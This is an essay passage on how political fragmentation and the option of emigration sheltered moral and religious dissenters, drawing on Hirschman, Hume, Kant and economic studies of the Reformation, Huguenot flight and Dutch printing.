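# Political fragmentation and exit as refuges for moral dissenters

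## Exit, voice and refuge: the argument and its terms

Political fragmentation is the division of a region among several authorities, none of which can command the others. Germany before unification and the Greek city-states were fragmented, while China under a single emperor was not. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers and historians have argued that fragmentation protects people whom one government would otherwise silence or harm. A heretic, a critic or a runaway can cross a border, and a reform that one ruler forbids may go ahead under a neighbouring one. If this argument is right, the number of governments in a region and how closely they cooperate affect how soon people there can challenge a practice such as slavery or the burning of heretics.

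Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a member resigns or a citizen emigrates. Hirschman called this exit. Or they can complain, organise and vote in the hope of changing things from within, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slow to leave. Hirschman thought it useful because it keeps those who care from leaving before they have spoken up.

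Exit and voice can help or hinder each other. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. But once the most demanding people have left, few remain to complain. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because the shippers with the most reason to protest had moved their goods to lorries.

Applied to governments, exit means leaving the reach of an authority instead of trying to change it. A dissenter may exit by walking across a river into another prince's land, but not by moving three hundred miles within the same kingdom. A refuge is a place whose authorities admit or tolerate people persecuted elsewhere and do not hand them back. The last condition matters because a country that lets fugitives in but returns them on request gives them only temporary safety.

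The argument applies differently to three kinds of people in this history. A moral dissenter rejects an accepted practice or belief of their society on moral or religious grounds. A victim flees a wrong and need not hold any unusual opinion. An enslaved woman who runs from a plantation, for example, may share most of her owner's religion. Helpers hide people, guide them over borders, print their books or vote to let them stay, and may never travel themselves. One person can be all three in a lifetime. A refuge helps a victim as soon as she arrives, provided nobody sends her back, but a dissenter's flight changes minds at home only if his writings get back there. Helpers live under the law of their own town or state, so their safety depends on how far that government can ignore the persecutor's demands.

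### From Hume to Scheidel

David Hume gave an early form of the argument in a 1742 essay on the arts and sciences, although the passage does not mention flight. He thought that small neighbouring states linked by trade limit both power and authority. Everyone in a small country hears of an act of oppression at once, while the government of a large one can oppress a distant province without alarming the rest. By authority Hume meant the hold of reputations and received opinions. Neighbouring peoples are jealous of each other and examine each other's ideas severely, so an error that spreads through one country tends to stop at the border. Borders did not stop a single school of philosophy from taking over all the universities under the medieval Catholic church, which Hume regarded as really one large state spread across many kingdoms.

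Hume's main contrast was China, where he thought science had progressed slowly because one teacher's authority spread easily through the whole empire. Yet he also thought that the emperor ruled with some moderation. The country had few dangerous neighbours, so its army was weak and the emperor had to fear revolt. Hume, whom later scholars put at the head of this tradition, thus allowed that subjects with nowhere to go might still restrain a ruler through the threat of revolt, a violent form of voice.

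Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Law* (1748), traced the difference to geography. He argued that mountains and seas divide Europe into moderate-sized states, where a government can rule by law and survive, while Asia's wide plains favour great empires, which only despotism can hold together. The contrast is crude. According to an entry in the online Dictionnaire Montesquieu, his Asia serves as Europe's structural "other", which obscures Asia's great diversity.

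His chapters on commerce hold up better and come closer to the modern argument. As the philosopher Céline Spector explains, Montesquieu gave great weight to the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place. It let persecuted Jews move their wealth out of a prince's reach, which made violent seizures imprudent even for a prince without scruples. Hirschman took Montesquieu's central point to be that self-interest, rather than reason or virtue, checks the passions of princes. Montesquieu also thought commerce created refuges, such as Holland. But he believed that while commerce might keep a moderate state from becoming despotic, it could not reform a despotic one. He thought Russia wished to leave its despotism and could not, because the operations of exchange contradicted all its laws.

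The French statesman Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot made flight itself central to the argument. In March 1778, two years after losing his post as minister, he wrote to the Welsh preacher Richard Price about the new American republic. In the letter, *Lettre de M. Turgot, Ministre d'État en France*, he welcomed the asylum that Americans were opening to the oppressed of all nations. He expected it to benefit even people who stayed in Europe, because the ease of escape "will oblige the European governments to be just and enlightened".

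Six years later, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) identified a different source of pressure on rulers, the rivalry between states. Kant argued that this rivalry had become so close that a ruler who restricted civic freedom would damage trade and so weaken his own power abroad. Rulers would therefore lift restrictions step by step and come to permit general religious freedom, provided they understood their own interest. Kant did not regard the rivalry as permanent and looked forward to a distant international government, though he conceded that mankind's vitality might go dormant in a secure union of states.

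The economists Potrafke and Vaubel (2016), in *The Interjurisdictional Migration of European Authors of Liberty, 1660*, group these writers under one "Hume-Montesquieu-Kant hypothesis" and name exit as its main mechanism. The label is convenient but simplifies the history somewhat, since Hume relied on scrutiny between neighbours and Kant on rivalry between states. In a footnote, Potrafke and Vaubel mention two other mechanisms, neither of which requires emigration. One is yardstick competition, the pressure a government faces when its subjects compare it with neighbouring governments. The other is war, during which rulers granted liberties to raise their troops' morale. On exit itself, they quote the economic historian Eric Jones, who wrote in 1981 that "Europe offered a series of refuges to the oppressed".

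The fullest recent version of this argument is *Escape from Rome* (2019) by the historian Walter Scheidel. He asks why no later power ruled as much of Europe as Rome had. He examines the candidates, from the emperor Justinian in the sixth century to the Habsburgs and Napoleon, and finds that none came close. After Rome fell, landowners held the troops and the revenue and the church held religious authority, so a new emperor would have had to conquer the continent and then build a tax system and subdue the nobles and bishops. A review from the libertarian Cato Institute quotes his conclusion that this system of separate states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents" and to capital.

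The strength of this argument is uncertain. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, the economist Koyama (2021) finds Scheidel's emphasis on fragmentation fairly persuasive and has stressed it in his own work, but he points out that nobody can yet say "how much it mattered" next to other causes. He adds that the case rests mainly on comparing Europe with China, and that India and the Middle East need more study. The historian Joel Mokyr attributes much of Europe's intellectual progress to thinkers who could move between states. But he notes in VoxEU that for long periods many separate rulers also divided India and the Middle East, and that Africa was more divided still, without any of these regions having an economic take-off like Europe's.

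That objection, like most of this literature, concerns economic growth. Whether fragmentation makes people less cruel to each other is a different question, because a country might prosper from mobile merchants and engineers while it goes on persecuting its heretics.

### Five links

To judge the argument it helps to break it into steps. Exit improves conduct at home if the following hold:

1. Someone can leave.
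2. Another authority admits them and does not hand them back.
3. In the new place they can organise and publish.
4. Their ideas, or their example, travel back.
5. Rulers at home restrain themselves, because departures hurt.

Nearly every step of the argument worked at one time and failed at another in the life of Giuseppe Mazzini, the Italian nationalist and republican, which Potrafke and Vaubel recount at some length. After several months in prison in the early 1830s, he left for Geneva and then France. In Marseille he founded a society called Young Italy and published a periodical for it, until the French authorities, under pressure from the government of Piedmont, wanted him to leave. He returned to Geneva, which soon came under pressure from Austria, Piedmont and France together.

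Switzerland's own fragmentation helped him only some of the time. The citizens of Grenchen, in the canton of Solothurn, voted to make him an honorary citizen because he had collected the region's folk songs. In 1836 the Swiss confederation told him to leave, and the cantonal government overruled Grenchen. When the confederation tried again to expel him after 1849, the cantons of Geneva, Vaud and Ticino protected him. London let him stay, but for a time the home secretary regularly opened his letters and passed the contents to the Austrian and Neapolitan governments.

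His ideas did reach home, and he returned too during the revolutions of 1848 and 1849, going first to Milan and then to Rome, where he became the leading member of the new republic's three-man government. The pope called in French troops, who defeated the republic. As for restraint, courts in his home state sentenced him to death in his absence in 1833 and again in 1858.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. People cannot leave when their government guards the border, as East Germany did with its wall in 1961. A neighbouring state may refuse to admit them because it shares the persecutor's beliefs or fears his army. A host may shelter exiles but forbid them to print, and if they do print, censors at home may stop the books. The last step is probably the least secure, because it assumes that the ruler regrets losing the people who leave. Turgot and Montesquieu had in mind subjects who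 took money, skill or reputation with them. A king who wants one religion in his country may welcome the departure of a poor sect, or even order it.

Some purposes need only part of the chain. A person is safe if they can leave and another authority lets them stay, whatever happens in the country they left. A ruler may show restraint even when hardly anyone leaves, since rulers can respond to the mere possibility of departures. Potrafke and Vaubel note that this complicates research, because the hypothesis concerns potential emigration but scholars can observe only actual emigration. Few people may leave a country because its government is mild or because its border is well guarded.

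### Two illustrations in numbers

The formulas below are illustrations. Their numbers are invented, and they serve only to show which quantities matter.

Suppose that *n* governments decide independently whether to tolerate some view, and that each does so with chance *p*. Any one of them refuses with chance 1 − *p*, and all of them refuse with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one refuge exists is therefore

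1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.05, the view is very unpopular, and a single empire has a 5% chance of tolerating it. The chance of finding at least one refuge rises to 40% among ten states and 99% among a hundred.

Governments rarely decide independently, however. They sign treaties, lean on each other and share beliefs. Let *c* be the chance that all of them act as one. In that event there is only one decision, and the chance of refuge falls back to *p*. The whole becomes

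*cp* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

| Number of states | All decide independently | All act as one with chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 14% |

Ten independent states thus help the dissenter far more than a hundred coordinated ones. Adding states to the hundred hardly helps, because at *c* = 0.9 the figure cannot exceed 14.5%. Lowering *c* to 0.8 raises it to about 24%. Hume made the same point about the medieval church. Latin Christendom had many princes, but for an unorthodox philosopher it could still be one jurisdiction. The arithmetic is the same whether the dissenter's doctrine is cruel or humane.

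A refuge on the map is of no use to a person who dares not set out for it, and a second formula describes that choice. Let *q* be the chance of getting away for good, *A* the worth of life abroad, *B* the worth of being caught, *k* the cost of the attempt and *H* the worth of staying. A person who weighs outcomes by their chances leaves when

*qA* + (1 − *q*)*B* − *k* > *H*

If *A* = 100, *B* = −50, *k* = 10 and *H* = 20, then at *q* = 0.6 the attempt is worth 60 − 20 − 10 = 30. This is more than the 20 from staying, so the person leaves. At *q* = 0.5 the attempt is worth 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so the person stays. The threshold is about 0.53, and near it a small change in the odds of capture can sharply raise or lower the number of people who leave. Hirschman's loyalty raises *H*, because family, language and faith make home worth more, even under a bad government. In Montesquieu's story, bills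 of exchange raised *A* because a merchant no longer arrived with nothing.

Real people may be more cautious than this, especially when capture means torture or when they must leave children behind. The odds of escape also affect people who stay. Potrafke and Vaubel think writers probably spoke more boldly where they could leave easily. If so, a high *q* strengthens voice as well as exit.

The formula also shows where the hope that exit will restrain rulers is weakest. A ruler who wants to keep the person with *q* = 0.6 can persecute less, as Turgot expected, and so raise the worth of staying from 20 to 30. But the ruler gets the same result by doubling the cost of the attempt from 10 to 20, by punishing more harshly so that *B* falls from −50 to −75, or by patrolling the border until *q* drops to 0.53. The government's choice depends on what each option costs, and patrols cost much less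 when a neighboring government agrees to send people back.

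## How local rulers sheltered the Reformation

A dissenter can find refuge without leaving home if the local ruler defies the higher authority that wants him arrested. This can happen where the higher authority gives the orders but the local ruler commands the soldiers. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Central Europe, worked like this in the sixteenth century. Several hundred princes, bishops and self-governing cities ran their own territories under an emperor chosen by seven of the leading princes, the Electors. The emperor could outlaw a man throughout the Empire, but he usually needed the man's own lord to arrest him.

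### Frederick the Wise and Luther

Martin Luther, a monk who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, made his objections to church practice public in October 1517. His ruler, Elector Frederick the Wise of Saxony, had founded the university where Luther taught. When the pope summoned Luther to Rome in 1518, Frederick had the hearing moved to German soil, according to Christian History Institute's *Luther’s Political Allies*. In 1520 the pope condemned Luther's teaching in a formal decree, and Frederick refused to carry it out.

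Frederick the Wise could protect Luther because the new emperor owed him a favour. Charles of Spain and Francis I of France had both spent huge sums bribing the Electors before the imperial election of 1519. Frederick was the pope's candidate, but he declined to stand, and Musée protestant's *Frederic the Wise (1463-1525)* credits him with supporting Charles, who won and became Charles V. So when the pope excommunicated Luther in January 1521, Frederick and other princes could press Charles to hear Luther first at the diet, the Empire's assembly, then meeting at Worms. Frederick also insisted that Luther have safe passage to and from Worms, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Martin Luther’s wise protector* describes.

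Luther refused to recant and left Worms on 26 April. On the road home, armed horsemen sent by Frederick pulled him out of his wagon, blindfolded him and took him by night to the Wartburg, one of Frederick's castles, where he lived for ten months disguised as a knight called Junker Georg. His companions did not know who the horsemen were. Friends heard that his enemies had killed him, and for weeks even Frederick's brother John did not know where he was, according to an older history excerpted on History Moments (2017).

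Charles issued his edict only on 25 May, after many members of the diet had gone home. It forbade anyone "to receive, defend, sustain, or favour the said Martin Luther" and ordered his capture (quoted in Heather 2022, *Tudor Minute May 25, 1521*). By then Luther had been hidden in Frederick's castle for about three weeks, and the staged kidnapping let Frederick disobey without announcing it. Frederick also seldom dealt with Luther directly, according to *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues 2020), a study of how Luther's contacts spread his movement. Most messages went through Frederick's secretary, George Spalatin, who received about 44% of all the letters Luther sent in his early career. Wikipedia's *Frederick III, Elector of Saxony* reports that Frederick also obtained an exemption from the edict for Saxony, which gave him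 some legal cover.

Frederick does not seem to have sheltered Luther because he agreed with him. He owned more than 17,000 relics, which pilgrims paid to venerate in the hope of shortening their time in purgatory, and Luther's attack on such practices threatened that income. The historian Alec Ryrie writes in *Protestants* that Luther never persuaded him, although Musée protestant counts him as the first imperial prince to convert. *Elector Frederick III of Saxony, called “the Wise” (1532)*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes him as a devout Catholic who acted largely for political reasons, to curb the papacy's power. A dissenter with this kind of protector is safe for as long as the protector's conflict with the central authority lasts. At the Wartburg, Luther translated the New Testament, and printers were selling it in 1522.

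### Hus and the medieval heresies

A century earlier, the Czech preacher Jan Hus had made similar complaints and also had powerful friends. After the church authorities drove him from Prague in 1412, Bohemian nobles lodged him in their castles and he went on writing. In 1414 he left their protection to attend a church council at Constance, after Sigismund, the German king, promised him safe conduct. The council imprisoned him anyway, Sigismund gave way, and in July 1415 the authorities burned him at the stake.

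Hus and Luther both travelled on a ruler's promise of safety. Hus's protectors were far away in Bohemia, and Sigismund badly wanted the council to succeed, whereas Luther's protector was a member of the assembly that heard him.

After Hus's death, Bohemian nobles and towns took up arms for his cause, beat several crusading armies, and in 1436 won the right to their own form of communion. Their support came too late to save him, but it kept his church alive in Bohemia for generations. Becker and colleagues therefore understate the Hussites' success when they list Hus with Peter Waldo in the twelfth century and John Wyclif in the fourteenth, as reformers whose movements either collapsed under repression or survived as isolated sects.

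Local shelter failed in southern France. Lords there tolerated the Albigensians, whom the church regarded as heretics, but the pope called a crusade against them in 1208, and the French crown eventually took over the region. The economists Johnson and Koyama write in *Legal Centralization and the Birth of the Secular State* (2012) that courts put almost nobody to death for heresy between the late fourth century and the middle of the twelfth, mainly because neither kings nor the church had the means to enforce one belief. From the thirteenth century they had those means. Emperor Frederick II decreed in 1224 that all heretics should burn, and two years later Louis VIII of France barred them from public office and seized their lands. Johnson and Koyama think the medieval movements were also easier to destroy because their followers lacked a strong common identity. Medieval France had many lords,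 but to protect dissenters they had to be able to hold out against a pope and a king acting together.

### Which rulers took the risk

One Elector's protection was enough to keep Luther alive, but Luther's church could spread only if other rulers adopted it. In the working paper *Adopting a New Religion* (2010), the economist Davide Cantoni studied which rulers did, using data on 103 territories of the Empire. Of these, 37 were free imperial cities, which answered to no lord except the emperor. He recorded whether each territory was Protestant by 1600 and looked for characteristics that predicted this. He measured size and power by each territory's assessed contribution to the imperial war tax.

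Powerful territories turned out to be less likely to convert. A contribution one standard deviation higher (the standard deviation measures how widely the territories differ) made adoption 23.6 percentage points less likely. Territories under bishops or abbots were also much less likely to convert, and so were those far from Wittenberg. After comments from referees, Cantoni (2011) revised the paper, with 119 territories and 43 free cities. His figures moved somewhat, and they depend even more on what else he takes into account:

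| Change in the chance of turning Protestant, in percentage points | 2010 draft | 2011 draft |
|---|---|---|
| War tax one standard deviation higher, with economic measures only | −23.6 | −22.7 |
| The same, with all measures together | about −13 | about −14 |
| Distance to Wittenberg one standard deviation greater, on its own | −17 | −20 |
| The same, with all measures together | about −12 | about −11 |
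| Ruled by a bishop or abbot, with all measures together | about −50 | about −50 |

The "all measures" figures for tax and distance are Cantoni's estimates multiplied by the standard deviations he reports. The effect of size falls by roughly 40% when the other characteristics are included, but it remains statistically significant. In the article published in the Economic Journal, Cantoni (2012) still concludes that distance to Wittenberg was a major determinant of adoption.

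Cantoni does not think the slow spread of news explains why distance from Wittenberg mattered. In 1519 the publisher Johannes Froben wrote to Luther from Basel, 602 kilometres from Wittenberg, that he had already sent 600 copies of Luther's works to France and Spain. Up to 1526 printers in Augsburg, 410 kilometres from Wittenberg, put out 201 editions of Luther, ten more than printers in Wittenberg did. Protestant preachers also arrived no later in more distant towns.

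He argues instead that distance mattered because it reflected the danger a prince faced. Until 1555, any prince who converted risked Charles sending troops to restore the old faith. In 1543 Charles made the ruler of Jülich-Kleve-Berg, a large duchy, give up turning Protestant, and in 1547 he defeated the Schmalkaldic League, the Protestants' military alliance. A strong Protestant neighbour lowered this risk. For example, with invented numbers, a prince might value the new church at 10 and stand to lose 50 if imperial troops came. If he stands alone and the chance of an attack is 0.3, his expected loss is 15, which is more than the 10 he would gain, so he stays Catholic. If neighbouring Saxony has already converted and might come to his aid, the chance may fall to 0.1. His expected loss is then 5, and he converts.

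In 1529, three days after the protest at the diet of Speyer that gave Protestants their name, Saxony, Hesse and the cities of Strasbourg, Nuremberg and Ulm signed a secret defensive pact, as Ryrie recounts. Cooperation among rulers usually leaves dissenters with fewer places to go, but these rulers were cooperating against the centre, and each new Protestant territory made the next one safer.

Cantoni tested this by following 74 territories, excluding the free cities, through five periods up to 1600. For each territory he calculated the share of neighbours that had already converted, giving nearer ones more weight. When that share rose by 0.2, the chance that the territory converted in the next period rose by about 15 to 17 percentage points. Neighbours' later conversions did not predict a ruler's choice, which counts against a regional trend that moved everyone at once. The influence of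 neighbours was weaker for large territories, which could defend themselves, and strongest in the 1530s, when the law was least clear.

If the military explanation is right, neighbours should have mattered more after Charles's victory in 1547, when the danger grew again, but they did not. Only three of the 74 territories converted between 1549 and 1555, however, so this is weak evidence against it. Rulers may also have simply copied their neighbours. Cantoni doubts this, because scholars such as Luther's colleague Philip Melanchthon travelled between courts to advise on the new church, and a prince could learn how to set one up without a neighbour's example. I find the military explanation more convincing, mainly because of the difference between large and small territories, but the data cannot rule out some imitation.

 

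### Fragmentation across Europe

Cantoni compared territories inside one fragmented empire, so he could not test whether fragmentation itself mattered. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse tested this in *How the Popes Helped Luther* (2024). The paper argues that territorial fragmentation was a precondition for the Reformation's spread, because it gave local rulers enough autonomy to protect reformers from central authorities and local rivals. Where one king held power, he could more easily adopt the new religion or crush it.

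She divided Europe into grid cells, counted the states in each cell at different dates, and compared this with the number of Protestant cities there. Cells with more states had more Protestant cities, even after she controlled for universities, monasteries, town populations and Protestant neighbours. Because the Reformation might have broken up territories, she also tested the number of states fifty years later. In four of five versions that number had no clear relation to Protestant adoption, and in the fifth the relation was negative. However, the evidence is thinner with more controls, because the number of observations falls from more than 18,000 in the simplest check to only 172 in the most demanding.

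*Tilly Goes to Church* argues that the Empire fragmented because medieval popes treated it as their chief rival and kept its emperors at war, often abroad, while princes and cities took control at home. The kings of England and France met less papal resistance and found it easier to centralise.

Sweden left the Roman church in the 1520s and England in the 1530s, each under a single king, so a country did not need many rulers to turn Protestant. But Gustav Vasa and Henry VIII acted after Luther's movement had survived its first decade in Germany, and either could have suppressed it in his own kingdom instead. Fragmentation probably mattered most at the start, when the movement needed only a few places where nobody could stamp it out.

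### Luther's letters, visits and students

In the Reformation's first decade, towns did more than princes. Becker and colleagues collected data on Luther's correspondence, his journeys and his students' home towns from before 1523, when the first towns formally adopted his reforms. The data include 234 letters, not counting those exchanged within Wittenberg and Erfurt, where he had lived. By 1530, 36% of the towns with any of these ties to Luther were Protestant, compared with 6% of the towns without them.

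Konstanz and Überlingen, eight miles apart across a lake, show how contact with Luther could help the Reformation take hold. Both were free imperial cities of similar size, and neither had a printing press in 1500. Konstanz, a bishop's seat, exchanged two letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the city council in 1525. Two years later the city adopted the Reformation and drove out its bishop. Überlingen, which had sent no students to Wittenberg, burned Luther's books, arrested Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic.

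Across 300 cities, personal ties to Luther and trade routes to towns that had already converted both predicted adoption of the Reformation. In simulations, neither was enough alone to reproduce the actual spread, according to an article in VoxEU. Towns already inclined to reform may have been the ones that sent students to Wittenberg, so the gap between 36% and 6% probably overstates Luther's personal influence. However, he also wrote to people in Leipzig and Mainz, which were centres of opposition.

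These results qualify the role of princes, but fragmentation remains just as important. Blarer needed only a majority on one city council, and no prince had authority over that council. In a centralised kingdom, the same five students would have come home to a town that could not decide its own religion.

### Printing, the Ottomans and church property

Luther had both the printing press and Frederick's protection, while Hus had neither a press nor a protector like Frederick, so comparing the two men cannot show which mattered more. Jared Rubin found that towns with an early press were about 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In Cantoni's sample of 249 cities, though, having a press had no significant effect once he included his other variables. Political fragmentation also helped printing. Presses in Bamberg and Erfurt, both in church territories, printed Luther's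 works, and no single authority could shut every workshop in the Empire.

The Ottoman wars are a more serious difficulty. Charles could not fight his Protestant princes while he needed their troops and money against the sultan, whose army besieged Vienna in 1529. In 1532, with Ottoman forces threatening again, he suspended the Edict of Worms and stopped the trials of Protestants at the Empire's high court. Johnson and Koyama cite the economist Murat Iyigun, who argues that the Ottoman campaigns enabled Protestantism to establish itself. If he is right, the princes' autonomy might not have been enough against an emperor who was not also facing the Ottomans. The wars fit a broad version of the fragmentation argument, in which a ruler's enemies abroad shelter his dissenters at home, because the Ottoman Empire was a rival that Charles could not command. But they weaken the narrower claim that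 many small states can protect dissenters by themselves.

Kings and dukes alike also stood to gain from defying Rome. A Protestant prince could take over monasteries and church lands, appoint the clergy and stop payments to Rome. Philip of Hesse was already planning to take control of church property during the Peasants' War of 1525. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman found that the Reformation moved resources on a large scale from religious to secular uses. But greed poorly explains which places converted. Cities with more monasteries per head were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant, and that link disappeared when Cantoni considered all his measures together. Princes often had to bargain with their nobles over the property and spend much of the income on the new churches.

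### Whose realm, his religion

Within five years of Charles's victory in 1547, the princes had recovered enough strength to win back the right to practise their faith, and in 1555 the Peace of Augsburg made the settlement permanent. Each territorial ruler could choose between the Catholic and Lutheran churches, and his choice bound his subjects. The rule became known as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose realm, his religion". Subjects who disagreed could conform or use the treaty's right to emigrate.

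The peace protected rulers who dissented from the emperor and gave them legal power over dissenters among their own subjects. Small states could persecute as well as large ones. Johnson and Koyama offer a model of why fragmentation may not bring tolerance. In it, a ruler gains legitimacy from an official religion but must spend resources punishing each heretic. If each region has its own typical beliefs, a local ruler can enforce a narrow creed with few punishments, because most of his people already hold it. A king who unites several regions must either punish a large part of his population or allow a wider range of beliefs.

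In France, the crown tried several thousand people for heresy in the 1540s and 1550s, then stopped treating Protestant belief as a crime in 1562. After decades of civil war, the Edict of Nantes of 1598 allowed both Catholicism and Protestantism in the kingdom. But a later king revoked the edict, and an earlier centralising state had chosen to punish the Albigensians. A centralising state could therefore move from persecution to toleration, but it did not always do so.

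In the Empire, rulers kept the power to impose their religion until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. That treaty fixed each territory's official church as it had been in 1624. A prince could still change his own faith, but he could no longer make his subjects follow him.

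## Religious emigration and what the emigrants did in their new homes

In the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, the emperor and the princes agreed that Lutherans under a Catholic prince, and Catholics under a Lutheran one, could sell their property and move with their families to another territory. Emigrants first had to pay any taxes they owed and buy themselves out of servile obligations, according to the clause translated in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*. Princes had just gained the power to impose a faith, and they accepted the right to emigrate partly because they feared that subjects who could not leave might rebel.

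Using the right to emigrate could be expensive, because a farmer might have to sell his land quickly for less than it was worth and then pay dues. Serfs were worse off, because their lords decided whether to release them, and most could not count on leaving until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The treaty of 1555 also protected only Catholics and Lutherans, so Calvinists and Anabaptists had no right to leave under it. The princes also promised not to protect each other's subjects against their own governments, so a prince could welcome a neighbour's emigrants but could not intervene for those who had stayed behind.

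Some rulers expelled dissenters instead of letting them choose whether to leave. In the archbishopric of Salzburg, Lutheran families asked to emigrate around 1730 and could not get permission. On 31 October 1731, Archbishop Leopold Anton von Firmian, who had spent years hunting for secret Protestants, ordered them all out. The Westphalian treaty entitled them to three years to settle their affairs, but Firmian called them rebels and gave those without property eight days. About 20,000 people had left by the following August. The king of Prussia settled most of them in East Prussia, where plague had emptied thousands of farms.

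### The Huguenots

Louis XIV of France wanted to keep his Protestants and make them Catholic. In October 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes, ordered the demolition of Huguenot (French Protestant) churches, and banned Huguenot services and schools. Pastors who refused to convert had two weeks to leave the kingdom. Laypeople were forbidden to leave. Men who tried faced the galleys, and women faced prison and confiscation of property, according to the text reproduced in Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (1995). In *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, van der Linden (2022) explains that Louis feared the pastors would preach resistance and hoped the next generation would grow up Catholic.

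The last article of his edict promised that laypeople could live and trade in peace if they held no services. The war secretary, Louvois, privately told the royal administrator of Normandy to ignore the promise and billet more soldiers in the homes of the most stubborn. Officials had used such billeting, known as the dragonnades, to force conversions since 1681. To stop people fleeing, eight navy ships patrolled the Norman coast, and guards searched every vessel going down the Seine from Rouen to Le Havre.

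Many Huguenots left anyway. Van der Linden puts the number at 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants by 1700, while *Background of the Huguenot Migration* gives 150,000 to 200,000 out of about 900,000. Both are roughly one in five. Banks (2026), in *Inventing the Refugee Crisis*, gives around 200,000. Some totals cover a longer period, such as Musée protestant's *The Huguenot Refuge*, which gives at least 200,000 between 1560 and 1760. The introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Edict of Potsdam* gives half a million exiles, which is far above the other figures and probably too high.

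The safety of those who fled east depended on how jurists interpreted a treaty in which the Swiss had agreed to extradite French fugitives. That treaty, and France's annexation in 1681 of Strasbourg, an ally of Bern and Zurich, led the Swiss to ask the jurists of Basel University whether they could take in people who had fled for their faith. Le Mans University's *Migratory flows (16th–19th century)* recounts that the jurists said the extradition clause did not apply to religious refugees, even though Basel lay in full view of the guns of a French fortress.

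Many exiles lived abroad on charity or badly paid work, and some went home because Louis kept offering to return their property if they did. Exiled pastors printed sermons that smugglers carried into France, where secret congregations read them aloud. Those congregations lasted until the crown legally recognised Protestant marriages in 1787. The exiles also lobbied William III, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic and from 1689 king of England, to make Louis restore the Edict of Nantes. Louis still refused after nine years of war with William and his allies.

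### Why Brandenburg-Prussia recruited refugees

Three weeks after the revocation, Elector Frederick William of Brandenburg offered the Huguenots "a secure and free refuge in all Our Lands and Provinces". His agents in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Cologne were to provide ships, money and passports. German History Intersections' *The Edict of Potsdam (October 29, 1685)* lists what settlers, except Catholics, would get on arrival: abandoned houses and free timber to repair them, six years without most taxes (ten if they built on empty land), help setting up workshops, and pastors who preached in French.

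Frederick William, a Calvinist ruling mostly Lutheran subjects, sympathised with his fellow believers. He also needed people, because the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 and the plague that came with it had emptied much of his territory. From February 1686 he turned away unskilled Huguenots, although they had suffered for the same faith as the skilled ones. Niggemann warns in *Confessional Migration* that religious migration cannot be cleanly separated from other kinds, and Brandenburg's policy shows that a host's motives could be mixed too.

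Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots came to Prussia. In *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, Hornung (2014) studied how they affected its textile industry. He matched the Prussian lists of French immigrants from 1700 with a government register of manufactories from 1802. The register covers 750 textile works in 342 towns. It gives the output, workers and looms of each works and, for most, the value of the materials used. Hornung estimated how much each works should have produced from its inputs, then tested whether works in towns with more Huguenots a century earlier produced more than estimated.

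For every extra percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700, its textile works produced about 1.5% more output from the same inputs in 1802. Huguenots averaged 5.8% of the population in towns that had taken in refugees, which implies a productivity advantage of roughly 9%.

Officials might have sent the refugees to towns that would have done well anyway. To deal with this, Hornung looked only at the differences in settlement that population losses in the Thirty Years' War could explain. Officials steered Huguenots towards emptied towns, and plague had killed people in poor and promising towns alike. On his fullest data, covering 186 works in 71 towns, this gave an estimate of 1.67, close to the 1.59 from the simpler method. But the losses predict settlement only weakly, scoring 5.7 on the usual test, where economists normally want at least 10.

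A comparison with other industries is more persuasive. Hornung found no clear link between Huguenot settlement and productivity among 694 factories making products such as leather, tobacco and metal goods. If officials had simply sent Huguenots to the towns with the best prospects, these industries should have prospered there too. More than half the Huguenot craftsmen in Berlin worked in textiles, and many government contracts required immigrant manufacturers to train local apprentices, so their skills could spread.

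However, no ruler in 1685 could have planned for a gain in 1802. Many of the early Huguenot manufactories made luxuries that few Prussians could buy, and they closed when the subsidies ended. The short-term benefit was smaller. Calculations by Magdeburg's city council in 1709 suggest that each Huguenot brought in about ten thalers a year, roughly the same as a native taxpayer, which was reason enough for a ruler with empty houses to admit them. France lost less than the exiles believed. Catholics soon took over the trades that Protestants had dominated, van der Linden notes, and war and taxation drained the kingdom far more than the emigration did.

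### Dutch presses, Bayle and Locke

More Huguenots went to the Dutch Republic than to any other country, according to Musée protestant. The republic was a union of seven provinces whose towns largely policed themselves. Under its founding treaty of 1579, nobody was to be investigated or persecuted for religion. In practice, the Calvinist church was privileged, and Catholics had to worship in buildings that did not look like churches.

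This loose government was especially useful to printers. In 1670 an Amsterdam publisher issued Spinoza's *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus*, which defended the freedom to philosophise. The title page omitted the author's name and falsely gave Hamburg as the place of publication. The Court of Holland banned the book in 1674, after it had spread across Europe. A ban depended on town magistrates being willing to enforce it, and many preferred to leave a profitable trade alone.

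Pierre Bayle, a French pastor's son, taught philosophy at the Protestant academy in Sedan until Louis XIV closed it in 1681. He then found a post in Rotterdam. In 1683 the Paris hangman burned his book defending the French Calvinists. Two years later the French authorities, unable to reach him, arrested his brother Jacob, who died in prison.

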